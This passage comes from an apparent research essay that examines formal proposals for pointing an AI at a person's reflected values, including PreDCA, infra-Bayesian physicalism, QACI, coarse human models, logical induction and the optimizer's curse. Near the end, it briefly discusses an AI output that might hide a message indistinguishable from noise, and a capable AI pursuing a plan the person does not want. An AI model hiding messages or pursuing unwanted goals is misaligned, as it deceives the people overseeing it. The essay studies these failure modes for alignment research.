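The AI's world model has to supply the inputs the person receives, the results of different policies, and any outside computer the person thinks with. It doesn't need to list particles, but it does have to represent the person in enough detail. Kosoy notes that a hypothesis might contain only a coarse-grained simulation of the person, which wouldn't count as an agent. The theory would then need a definition of a coarse-grained agent, or a proof that such a simulation always contains a real agent with similar goals.

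PreDCA uses the person's goals as they were before the AI existed, so the AI can't improve its score by changing the person. The AI does have to reconstruct the past, and one commenter worried that missing or faked evidence could mislead it. That would make the AI's estimate less accurate, but the definition would still refer to the real user. Simulated impostors that make an AI believe they created it are a separate danger.

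### Sets of distributions and false models

The physicalist theory builds on a broader framework, infra-Bayesianism, which nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* (an online mathematics encyclopedia entry) describes as a theory of learning for agents whose class of models need not contain the true distribution. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* traces the framework to "imprecise probability", which uses sets of distributions where ordinary probability theory uses one.

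A set of distributions can contain the true one even if no program generates it. Suppose that in a stream of bits, every even-numbered bit is 0 and a halting oracle determines every odd-numbered bit. The stream is outside the hypothesis class of a universal prior. But an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all distributions in which the even-numbered bits are 0, and that set includes the true stream. If an agent gains a point for each correct guess, loses one for each wrong guess and may pass, it can be sure of 500 points from the first 1,000 bits by guessing 0 for the even-numbered bits and passing on the odd-numbered ones.

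If the truth is in the set, the agent's expected loss is guaranteed not to exceed the worst case it planned for. This protects against an incomplete model, but if the model is false, the set can still leave out the truth. AIXI-atomic would gain nothing from a set that allowed any behavior as long as the universe consisted of classical atoms, because the real universe isn't made of them. A set that allows anything always contains the truth, but its worst case is equally bad whatever the agent does, so it gives no reason to prefer one action to another.

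An agent must also learn which of its sets fits the world. The usual guarantee is a regret bound, a limit on how much the agent loses by not knowing the right hypothesis from the start. In 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still listed the lack of such bounds for physicalist agents as the biggest gap in the theory. Kosoy has since argued that an agent cannot, in general, learn the right physical hypothesis, because an experiment might cause irreversible harm. An agent can still learn facts about computable mathematics if it has enough computing power and the side effects of computing are negligible.

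### When more computation is always better

The original bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, because even if the lamp is always off, the program might affect something the model leaves out. This has an odd effect on the agent's values, since the agent plans for the worst case. Suppose the program is a person's whole life. If the life is pleasant, the agent's loss is 0 if the program runs and 10 if it doesn't. If the life is miserable, the losses are reversed. The table gives the worst case under the original transform and under the revised one in Ogren's post.

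| Hypothesis | Pleasant life, original | Miserable life, original | Pleasant life, revised | Miserable life, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp shows the output | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lamp is always off | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Under the original transform, the agent has a reason to bring about the pleasant life but none to prevent the miserable one. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. Roughly, the more computations a universe runs, the better. Destroying everything is then always the worst outcome, and creating another, disconnected world can never make things worse. Most people can imagine a life or a world that is worse than nothing, so such a goal can't express their values correctly.

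Kosoy and Appel argued that an AI with this flaw would probably still serve its user well, because it should rarely have to choose between total destruction and something worse. They made an exception for an AI that served several people, because it might create a separate world for each of them, and one person's world could be full of things that another considers atrocities. A year later, Kosoy called monotonicity the strongest objection to the theory and reported that every known solution required accepting something philosophically strange.

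Kosoy then found a revision that removes it, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* sets out the revision with proofs. The conservative bridge transform keeps only the cases in which physics reveals as little as possible about the programs, and any others needed for consistency. In effect, a program runs only if the hypothesis requires it to. The last column of the table therefore has a 0 where the original transform gives a 10.

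The revision weakens the protection against changes of detail. Ogren gives an example with one physical state and complete ignorance about a program's output. The conservative transform implies that the program isn't running, but once the agent learns the output, the transform implies that it is. Finer physical states can cause the same reversal. With a model of the lamp alone, the conservative transform implies that the program isn't running, but adding the chip to the model reverses the result. A person could be missing from a coarse model in the same way. The reverse error is less of a worry. The conservative transform never adds possibilities to those the original allows, so if the original transform implies from a coarse model that a program must be running, both transforms will also imply this with a finer model.

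### Does the transform find people or only information about them?

A published critique of PreDCA objects that the bridge transform detects which outputs the physical world contains information about, rather than which programs the world runs. For example, one program might search for a contradiction in a formal theory while another searches for a proof that the theory is consistent. If exactly one of them will succeed, the result of either reveals the result of the other. A universe that runs only one of them therefore contains information about both outputs, so the bridge transform counts both as running. The critic doubted that a small repair could remove this problem, because it follows so naturally from the theory behind the bridge transform.

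Kosoy accepts that programs known to be functionally equivalent count as the same, so anything equivalent to an uploaded human is an uploaded human. The critic then described a program that simulates a person in a room. The person gets an electric shock if a computer finds a contradiction, and the program outputs only whether the person screamed. An ordinary search for the contradiction could give the same output without simulating anyone. Kosoy replied that a person also produces many other outputs along the way. The ordinary search determines none of these, so the transform wouldn't find a person in it. The critic accepted this answer.

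It is a good answer, but it requires a lot from the AI's hypotheses. They must connect the physical world to the steps of the person's thinking, as well as to the final reply, to distinguish the person from a process that reaches the same conclusion by a shortcut.

The critic also doubted that PreDCA could distinguish humans from other agents without a very accurate model of human thinking. Kosoy replied that the newer version doesn't need one, because it counts an agent as a user if its loop with the AI is tight enough, and the AI discards any hypothesis with no user or more than one. The critic worried most that the AI would still have to search an enormous space of hypotheses, any of which might be dangerously wrong. Kosoy proposed looking for an algorithm that provably handles this problem, as some cryptographic protocols are provably secure against every attack within their assumptions.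 Nobody has found such an algorithm yet, but Kosoy still hopes to build a superintelligent AI on a related design, called computational superimitation, after much more work on the theory and tests on small models.

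## How coarse may a model of a person be?

A limit on running time rules out simulating a person atom by atom, so a definition like Christiano's would probably end up with a coarse-grained model, which tracks only larger-scale variables. The model has to reach the conclusions that the person would reach, but it can be wrong about some of what goes on in the person's head.

Many physical facts about a person make no difference to the conclusions they reach. A retired judge who reads an appeal on Monday and again on Thursday has molecules in different places each time, but usually gives the same ruling. Rulings that stay the same despite such changes can't depend on where particular atoms are. Other cases are so close that the ruling might depend on how well the judge slept, so there is no single answer for a model to match. If the judge's own rulings differ between days 5% of the time, a model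 that disagrees with the judge about 5% of the time may be as good a stand-in as the judge on another day, provided that its errors don't all favor the same side.

### A test for leaving things out

A value pointer refers to what a person would conclude if someone changed their circumstances, for example by giving them a new question or a powerful computer. So a coarse model has to give the right results when something in it changes. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) provides a formal test of this, which compares a detailed model *M*_L with a coarse model *M*_H. A function τ (tau) translates each detailed state into a coarse one, and ω (omega) translates detailed interventions into coarse ones. An intervention sets some variables from outside and lets the others respond.

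There are two ways to predict the coarse result of an intervention. One is to intervene in the detailed model, see what happens, and then translate the result. The other is to translate the intervention first and carry it out in the coarse model. If the two always agree, the coarse model is an exact abstraction of the detailed one. It is an approximate abstraction with error α if they never differ by more than α:

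$$\max_{u,\,x}\; d\big(\tau(M_L(u,x)),\; M_H(\tau_U(u),\omega(x))\big)\le\alpha$$

Here *x* is an intervention, *u* stands for background conditions, τ_U translates those conditions, and *d* measures the distance between two coarse states. The full definition uses the τ_U that gives the smallest error.

Suppose a tiny brain has four input cells, each on or off, that send signals of strength 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 when they are on. An output cell adds up the signals. The coarse model keeps only the number of input cells that are on, and predicts that the total equals that number. If an experimenter switches on just the first two cells, the detailed model gives a total of 1.9. In the coarse model, the same intervention translates to "two cells on", so the predicted total is 2. The error is 0.1, and no other pattern gives a larger error, so α is 0.1.

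Now suppose the brain answers yes when the total is at least 2 and no otherwise. With fewer than two cells on, both models answer no, and with more than two, both answer yes. The table shows what happens with exactly two.

| Cells switched on | Detailed total | Detailed answer | Coarse total | Coarse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second, or first and third | 1.9 | No | 2 | Yes |
| First and fourth, or second and third | 2.0 | Yes | 2 | Yes |
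| Second and fourth, or third and fourth | 2.1 | Yes | 2 | Yes |

If *d* counts a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0, then α is 1, the worst possible value, even though the totals never differ by more than 0.1. So "accurate to within 10%" means little until we specify what the model is accurate about. For a value pointer, the model needs to be accurate about the person's final conclusion.

The worst case may be too strict a standard. Beckers and colleagues point out that someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't worry about a heater that superheats one corner and freezes the rest. They therefore offer a measure that averages the error over the ways a coarse intervention could come about. If all six pairs of cells are equally likely, the average error for "two cells on" is 1/3. If the brain's senses produce the two troublesome pairs only 1% of the time, the average error is 0.01. But a definition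 that gives someone unlimited computing power and a thousand years to think puts them in a situation their senses have never produced. Pairs that were rare in ordinary life could be common there.

The test also helps when the physics is false. The ideal gas law predicts real gases well even though it wrongly treats molecules as frictionless balls. More generally, Beckers and colleagues prove that if a coarse model is an exact abstraction of a detailed one, and the detailed one is within α of the truth, then the coarse model's error is at most *k*α. Here *k* is the largest factor by which translating from the detailed model to the coarse one magnifies a difference. So errors about quarks are harmless if they shrink when translated into a person's opinions. But errors can grow near a tie. If a slightly wrong signal strength changes a total from 1.99 to 2.00, and the coarse model keeps only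 the answer, an error of 0.01 becomes an error of 1, so *k* is at least 100.

Nobody can run this test on a human, because nobody has the detailed model. The available evidence comes from much smaller brains and from models of what people choose.

### Worms and flies

Brain researchers draw a similar distinction. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs, and an emulation as one that also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. The diary contains far too little information to determine what the writer's brain is like.

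Researchers don't yet know which details an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues say that electrical connections between neurons, hormones, glial cells (which support neurons) and even the shapes of individual molecules might matter, and that only experiments can settle the question. Even the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, remains hard to emulate. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, but when others measured how activity spreads between 23,433 pairs of neurons in its head, the signals often took different routes from those in the diagram. Some signals travel outside the synapses, the junctions that the diagram records. Neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms can predict a worm's brain activity for only about 20 seconds. The largest sample of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimeter, and researchers have fully checked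 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

The most informative test so far is a model of a fruit fly. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, modeled 172,433 neurons using the wiring diagram, or connectome, of one adult female. They treated each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. They fitted no parameters themselves, but took them all from an earlier model, whose makers had adjusted only synapse strengths. Then they put the network in a simulated body and had it search for odor sources in nine walled arenas.

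The table gives the share of odor sources that the flies reached.

| Condition | Sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Each neuron keeps its number and type of connections, but with shuffled partners | 18% |
| Measured wiring, with recorded leg commands replayed and the senses off | 2% |

So the pattern of connections matters a great deal, while much of the chemistry inside each neuron doesn't seem to matter for this task. But when Minnick and colleagues checked the wiring against 15 pathways whose function in real flies is known, only seven fully passed. One failure was the giant fiber, which triggers an escape jump and relies on electrical connections that the wiring diagram leaves out.

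The fly navigates by a rule that the researchers wrote by hand, which turns it toward the stronger side of an odor. The network supplies one number to that rule, for how attractive the odor is. When the researchers removed the mushroom body, a region of 4,608 neurons in this model, the fly reached none of three odor sources. When they then set the number by hand to 1.44, close to its normal value, the fly reached all three, so a constant could replace the whole region for this task.

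That constant would not work for a fly that had to learn. In another experiment, the researchers let certain synapses weaken when the fly received a punishment signal with an odor. The number fell from 1.41 to −0.33, and afterward none of the 20 flies reached the odor's source, though all had before. A fly with the number fixed at 1.44 would have kept walking toward the odor.

A test of learning exposed another fault in the model. Simulated flies that received the punishment signal without the odor avoided the odor too, so they hadn't learned to link the two. About two thirds of the model's cells that represent odors were active even when there was no odor. In real flies, only 5–10% of these cells respond to a given odor. After the researchers cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15%, the simulated flies learned to avoid the odor only if it came with the signal. Both versions found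 the source every time before training, so testing only navigation would have given no reason to prefer one to the other.

Single neurons have the same problem. *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes* describes model neurons with different internal settings that behave alike under normal conditions but respond differently when the potassium around them changes.

A convincing body can hide a poor brain model. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, although its own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the work a first step. Carboncopies, an organization that promotes brain emulation, responded by asking for agreed definitions and measures of success. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that two weeks after the announcement, other researchers showed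 a network based on a worm's connectome controlling a fly's body. Minnick and colleagues explain that this network worked through a decoder trained to imitate real flies. The decoder made the body walk like a fly regardless of which brain was modeled.

### Models of what people choose

A definition that fits a program to someone's recorded behavior might produce something closer to Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained a large language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur often predicts people's next choices better than models psychologists designed for a particular task.

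Predicting a person's next choice is easier than acting like the person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur both ways in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. In one task, a player repeatedly chooses between two options, one that gives a reward 80% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time. After 50 choices the odds swap, and people soon switch. Centaur predicted individual choices in this task better than the language model it came from. But when it played the task itself, with only its own earlier choices as history, it adapted less well than that language model, and in some runs it never switched.

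Two other tasks gave similar results. People explore unfamiliar options more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur had trained on this task, but it didn't reproduce the difference when it played alone. In a card-sorting test outside its training, Centaur made far more errors than people do. A value pointer needs a model that can act alone, because nobody can keep correcting a simulated person's thoughts with real ones.

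Other critics dispute that Centaur is a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models only behavior, since it proposes no mechanism for human thought. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a test of outputs alone can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. Namazova and colleagues reply in effect that a simulator needn't explain anything to be useful, and compare it with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modeling how they fold. That seems right for a value pointer as long as the simulator's answers are accurate. But the mechanism matters when there are no human answers to check against, as with a thousand years of reflection, because the only reason to trust the model then is that it works the way the person does.

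*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) supports Centaur in one respect. It compares 14 language models trained on the same data, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. The models changed which information they used to suit the task, which is hard to explain if they had only learned shortcuts. Larger models had little advantage on experiments like those in the training data, but did better on unfamiliar ones. So two models can score about the same on familiar questions and differ on new ones, as the two versions of the fly did.

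A value pointer is about one person, but Centaur's training data don't follow one person from task to task. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026, *Cross-Centaur*) therefore had 591 people each do several of 12 tasks, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. The table covers the harder case, where the two tasks differ in kind. It shows the typical probability (the geometric mean, calculated from the published scores) that each model gave to people's actual answers. Qwen3-14B is an ordinary language model not trained on these experiments.

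| What the task involves | Qwen3-14B | Centaur | Cross-Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning which option pays | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Weighing risks and delays | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Judging categories and quantities | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Sharing and cooperating | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Some choices are partly random, so even a perfect model would score well below 1. Asano and colleagues also found that the gains depended on using the right person's earlier choices, which suggests that Cross-Centaur learns something about individuals. But the gains are small, and smallest for sharing and cooperating, the tasks closest to moral judgment. The median participant finished in 36 minutes, and none of the tasks involved reconsidering one's values.

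### When every hypothesis is wrong

Collecting more records doesn't necessarily fix a coarse model. Bayesian updating gives more weight to hypotheses that predict the data well. If one of them is true, enough data will usually favor it. If the hypothesis class is misspecified, so that none is true, belief normally settles on whichever wrong hypothesis comes nearest in prediction:

$$h^*=\arg\min_h\;\operatorname{E}_{x}\,D\big(P_{\text{person}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_h(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

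Here *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from de Blanc's method, measures how badly hypothesis *h* predicts the person's response to a situation *x*. The average, E, covers only situations like those in the records, so how *h* behaves in other situations doesn't affect the result.

Namazova and colleagues give a simple example of a model that predicts well but acts badly. It repeats its previous choice with some fixed probability. Suppose someone makes 100 choices in the two-option task and switches once, soon after the odds swap. An AI considers only two hypotheses, that the person repeats the last choice 98% of the time or that they toss a coin. The record has a probability of about 0.003 under the repetition hypothesis and 2⁻⁹⁹ under the coin hypothesis, which is about 10²⁷ times smaller. If the AI began with equal belief in both, it is now practically certain that the repetition hypothesis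 is the right one.

Suppose the person's favorite option stopped paying altogether. The person would give up on it after a few tries, but the repetition hypothesis predicts only an 18% chance that they would switch at all in the next ten choices. Another thousand records of the same kind would make the AI more confident without improving this prediction. If the AI considered a third hypothesis, in which the person learns from rewards, it would soon find that one the most probable.

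Coarse models make this kind of error likely, since a limit on running time deliberately excludes the true world from the hypothesis class. The error need not be a disaster, as in the case of AIXI-atomic and the typed messages. It matters only if the nearest wrong model gives wrong answers to the questions the definition depends on. A better AI could correct the error if only the AI's working beliefs are misspecified, but if the definition itself selects the wrong model, a better AI will only work out that model's conclusions more accurately.

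### A hundred consultations

Long reflection can turn small faults into large ones. In QACI, the person can end their week of thinking by passing notes to another copy of themselves, who starts a new week. Suppose that each consultation goes right 99% of the time, and that a single failure ruins everything after it. The chance that 100 consultations all go right is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

That is only about two years of thinking. This is the numerical form of the fragility objection, that a very good model of a person can still be more likely than not to lead to a wrong result.

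Leake proposes redundancy as the remedy. The person can set up many copies of themselves in a large network, so that if one of them is hit by a truck during the week, later copies can notice and rely on the others. Suppose that five copies answer at each step and the majority decides. A step now fails only if at least three of them fail. If they fail independently, the chance of that is

$$10(0.01)^3(0.99)^2+5(0.01)^4(0.99)+(0.01)^5\approx 0.00001$$

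All 100 steps then go right about 99.9% of the time. Over a thousand years of weekly steps (about 52,000), five copies would get every step right about 60% of the time, and seven copies about 98%. If every failure is as obvious as a missing reply, one working copy is enough, rather than a majority.

This result depends on the copies failing independently, but five copies made from the same model have the same faults. If the model lacks the person's tendency to grow bitter, for example, all five copies lack it and will agree with each other. In the next table, each copy still fails 1% of the time, but in some of those cases all five fail together.

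| How often all five copies fail together | Chance that all 100 steps go right |
|---|---|
| Never | 99.9% |
| 0.1% of steps | 90.4% |
| 0.5% of steps | 60.6% |
| 1% of steps | 36.6% |

In the last row, every failure is shared, so extra copies don't help. Even in the second row, nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared failures, so adding more copies would barely help. In a world without chance events, copies given exactly the same question would write the same reply, right or wrong. Varying the wording or the order of the arguments would make their accidental errors more independent, but it wouldn't give them a trait that the model lacks.

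Voting also requires answers that can be counted. Five copies can vote on whether to continue, but if each writes an essay about justice, the essays will all be different, and another copy with the same blind spots as the writers would have to judge them.

Sharing one search among consultations can reduce the risk of error. Each time QACI searches the possible worlds for the question blob, it may find the wrong place, and these errors might accumulate. Leake therefore has the definition find the question once and pass its location to all later consultations. If each search were right 99% of the time, 100 separate searches would all succeed only 37% of the time, whereas one shared search would succeed 99% of the time. If the shared search goes wrong, however, so does every consultation.

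The simple calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because people can correct their own mistakes. Suppose each step still has a 1% chance of introducing an error, but each copy has a 20% chance of noticing and undoing an error it inherits. Over a long chain, the reasoning is then on the right track about 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or 95%, of the time, however many steps there are. A person who keeps notes and rereads old arguments is more like this than like a chain that fails at the first error. But if the model's judgment itself is faulty, the copies may never notice their errors.

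So the fragility objection is weak when faults are random but strong when they are systematic. *What is paul-boxing?* replies to the objection by comparing a brain to a computer: flipping random bits would harm a computer, but that hardly matters for predicting what it will do unless bits are expected to flip. The simulated fly even tolerated a good deal of random damage. After Minnick and colleagues removed 20% of its neurons at random, it still reached an average of 2.5 of three odor sources. When they removed just the 1% with the most synapses, it reached none, mainly because its legs had almost stopped working.

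Redundancy protects against systematic faults only if the copies are wrong in different ways. Designers could build models of several people, or fit several kinds of model to the same person's records, and act only where the conclusions agree. Models of different people would still share any fault in the method that produced them, and models of the same person would all miss anything that can't be inferred from that person's records.

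## Can an AI with limited computing power use a definition it cannot evaluate?

Even if a definition refers to the right person and its model of that person stays accurate over a thousand years of reflection, no real computer can search through QACI's infinitely many worlds or carry out that much reflection. An AI therefore has to act on estimates of the person's verdict. *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* allows for this. It proposes finding a goal that would lead an oracle with unlimited computing power to act well, then building a real AI that is "good enough to take satisfactory actions".

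### The guessing defense

Leake defends this plan by pointing out that people already make sound guesses about questions whose literal answers would require the history of the universe, such as what a particular boy is thinking about. A character in the dialogue objects that people can guess this because they are human like the boy, whereas an AI would be alien. Leake replies that the AI could ask people. Leake doesn't expect it to need much help, but being able to ask shows that it could make reasonable guesses.

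An AI that can't evaluate the definition can still predict its easy verdicts. Almost anyone would bet that a decent person won't end up in favor of poisoning a city's water, however long they reflect. But nobody knows how much weight that person would finally give to the suffering of insects, and asking people would only tell the AI that people disagree.

Interviewing people also fits awkwardly with the rest of the plan. Leake wants the first AI to return a single action, then halt, and have no other effect on the world, so it can't interview anyone before it chooses. It would have to rely on what it already knew or choose an action that started the interviews.

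### Uncertainty about mathematics

QACI's formula for scoring actions is deterministic and takes no input from the AI. The true scores are therefore fixed, like the digits of pi, whatever the AI does. Leake leaves uncertainty about these scores out of the formula and treats it as part of the AI's beliefs.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't cover logical uncertainty, which thinking can reduce without any new observations. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give the example of a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, which is empirical uncertainty. Our uncertainty is logical if we know the input but haven't had time to work out the result. But the laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is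 a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

The alternative in "Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and a theorem prover slowly outputs proofs. Each day, traders place orders based on the prices. The traders are programs whose running time may grow only polynomially with the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. For example, if "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, a trader who buys one share a day makes 50 cents a day once the proof appears.

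A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can run one. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader, and each day it finds prices at which the large trader can make almost no profit.

Such a market learns patterns long before it can prove them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes far longer on each new input, and no general proof of the pattern exists. A logical inductor eventually assigns high probability to the output being 0, 1 or 2 on each new input, well before it could run the program. If no efficient method predicts remote digits of pi, the inductor assigns about a 10% probability to the next one being a 7. This supports the guessing defense, since it shows that a reasoner can have sensible beliefs about computations it hasn't run.

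Some statements about QACI's infinite sums may have neither a proof nor a disproof. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proofs would estimate whether a statement is provable, not whether it is true. Logical induction avoids this by valuing a trader's shares in every assignment of truth values consistent with the proofs so far. One share in a statement and one in its negation are then worth $1 together, even if nobody ever settles which is true.

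### What the guarantees leave out

The guarantees concern infinite sequences of questions, with no deadline. Let φₙ be the *n*th statement in a sequence, ℙₙ(φₙ) its price on day *n*, and *p*ₙ the right probability. The market learns the right probabilities "in a timely manner" if

$$\text{for every } \varepsilon>0 \text{ there is an } N \text{ such that } |\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)-p_n|<\varepsilon \text{ for all } n>N$$

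Nothing limits the size of *N*. The prices could be nonsense for the first million days, because traders can make only a finite profit in that time. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable function gives a waiting time after which every provable statement will have a price close to $1. Such a function would let a computer decide whether any given statement is provable, which is impossible. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a task will need. An AI with one important question and a fixed amount of computation therefore has no guarantee about its answer.

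A theorem about bias comes closer to what a value pointer needs. The average gap between price and truth shrinks to zero if an efficient program can find out whether each statement is true before the market prices the next one. Without this feedback, even a good reasoner can be wrong in the same direction for a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence in which one remote digit of pi decides the first ten statements, another decides the next hundred, another the next thousand, and so on. A price of 50 cents is right for each statement, but all the statements in a group may turn out true.

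Nobody can observe what a person would conclude after a thousand years of reflection, so an AI gets no such feedback about it. If the AI extrapolates from short reflections to long ones, its errors could all be in the same direction, as they are within one of those groups, and nothing would correct them.

Later work extends the approach from beliefs to choices. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) considers an agent that can take either 0.6 or the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi. Under standard decision theory, the agent's only guidance is to calculate the digit. If the digit is unpredictable in practice, the sensible choice is 0.6, since the other option is worth 0.5 on average.

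Their agent faces a series of such choices. It considers a set of strategies, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. If a strategy keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent has to keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall well short of the promises. The agent's own estimates mustn't be too high either. If *e*ₜ is its estimate at step *t* and *r*ₜ the reward it then receives, the long-run average must satisfy

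$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\le 0$$

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent eventually does at least as well as the average reward of any option whose rewards are random. But it may choose badly at first, and they say that no theory could give the right odds for a bet on a single open conjecture. The agent also has to see its rewards, and for a value pointer the reward is the person's verdict, which the AI never sees. The agent tests a strategy by doing what it recommends, which is acceptable for small bets but not for irreversible actions.

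### What would count as an approximate prediction?

In an online discussion with Christiano about how an AI could learn human values, Kosoy raised a more basic difficulty. Exact predictions of a very long deliberation may be infeasible, and it is hard to say what makes an approximate prediction valid without first specifying the goal in some other way. For example, the person's deliberation might end in a thousand-page constitution, which the AI predicts correctly except for one missing "not". The prediction is almost perfect by word count, but whether the error matters depends on which sentence it is in, and judging that requires knowing something about the person's values.

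Christiano agreed that exact prediction is infeasible, but replied that the AI should treat the person's utility function as an unknown quantity and choose the action with the highest expected utility, which doesn't require predicting a verdict. The person's scores then determine which errors matter.

Suppose an AI doesn't know whether a person would end up caring more about health or about freedom. It gives these outcomes probabilities of 55% and 45%, and it is well calibrated, meaning that things it considers 55% likely happen 55% of the time. The table gives invented scores for three plans.

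| Plan | Score if health matters more | Score if freedom matters more | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a new vaccine | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.855 |
| Make exercise compulsory | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.6125 |
| Do nothing | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.445 |

An AI that acted on the most probable verdict would make exercise compulsory, with an expected score of about 0.61. Christiano's AI would offer the vaccine. If it could compute the verdict exactly, it would choose the better of these two plans in each case and average 0.8825, so not knowing the verdict lowers its expected score by less than 0.03. In many practical choices, one option may similarly do well on almost any view the person might reach.

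Kosoy doubted that an AI could form good enough expectations about such a goal. The best feasible predictor of a function may need built-in information that is as hard to compute as the function itself. The AI can avoid this problem if someone can efficiently generate questions together with correct answers, because it can then learn from the examples. For factoring, someone can multiply two primes to get a number whose factors are already known, even if finding them from the number alone would be hard. Similarly, generating random proofs produces theorems that are known to be true. But these theorems have short proofs, and a predictor trained on them may do very badly on statements without short proofs, which probably include a person's conclusions after a thousand years.

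Christiano conceded that an optimal predictor was almost certainly out of reach, but thought that a human could still try to maximize the output of an elaborate reflective process as well as they can, and that this would be enough. The AI would have to be close to optimal only at shorter-term tasks such as gathering resources. This is plausible if the AI's rough idea of the person's values is right about what matters most. Otherwise, skill at the shorter-term tasks makes things worse. In a separate exchange with Christiano, Jessica Taylor warned that a system that is good at predicting plans toward an objective but bad at predicting the human's objective might output a very effective plan for something the person doesn't want.

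### Choosing the highest estimate

Even small, unbiased errors can lead an AI to choose a worse action when it compares many. Suppose one action has a true score of 0.8 and all the others have 0.5. The AI's estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, and it picks the action with the highest estimate.

| Number of actions with a true score of 0.5 | Average of the highest estimate among them | Chance that the AI picks the good action |
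|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 41% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 3% |

Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest one tends to be too high, because a high estimate can come from a good action or from a lucky error. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The random garbage in QACI's weighted average has a similar effect, but that is a flaw in the definition, whereas here the AI chooses badly even though the definition is right.

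The AI can correct for this if it understands its own errors. With a million bad actions, an action estimated at 0.99 has only about a 3% chance of being the good one, so its expected score is about 0.51. A well-calibrated AI would then prefer a familiar action that it knows to be worth 0.6. But if the AI wrongly believes that its errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, and considers only true scores of 0.5 and 0.8, the same estimate makes it practically certain that it has found the good action. The correction therefore depends on how well the AI knows its own unreliability, which is hard to learn without feedback.

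Errors may also depend on how an action came about. In the discussion with Kosoy, Christiano imagined someone who would be very unhappy if an AI's output contained a hidden message. A well-hidden message looks like random noise, so the AI may know exactly what the person wants and still be unable to tell whether its output contains one. "There is probably no message here" is an excellent estimate for noise from a random-number generator but a terrible one for the output of a process that hides messages. So an AI can be well calibrated about typical actions and still be badly wrong about the one it takes.

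Oesterheld and colleagues' rule against overestimation would eventually detect an agent that repeatedly chose actions because it had overestimated them, but only if the agent saw its rewards. A simpler protection is to consider fewer actions. In the table, an AI that compares the good action with ten others does well despite its errors.

### Starting with a weaker AI

A commenter on *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* wanted to see QACI solve easier problems before anyone relied on it for alignment in general. The commenter recalled an idea, possibly from the researcher Nate Soares, that alignment strategies should "scale and degrade gracefully", and that avoiding catastrophe shouldn't depend on a superintelligence. Ideally, people could raise a system's capabilities gradually and stop as soon as it could solve the most urgent problem.

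Orthogonal replied that it had recently changed QACI to score actions instead of worlds. A weaker system could then give a weaker but useful output, such as a textbook from the future or readable advice on getting through the most dangerous period. A stronger one might explain how to build an AI that accepts correction.

The change helps with estimation. Predicting whether a person would approve of a page of sound medical advice is much easier than predicting what they would think of an entire future, and people can read the page before they act on it. But scoring actions doesn't make a weak AI choose modest ones. It picks whatever action it estimates to be best, and if its errors are largest for ambitious actions, it is most likely to overrate those. The designers would have to restrict its outputs directly, for example by allowing only short texts that experts can check.

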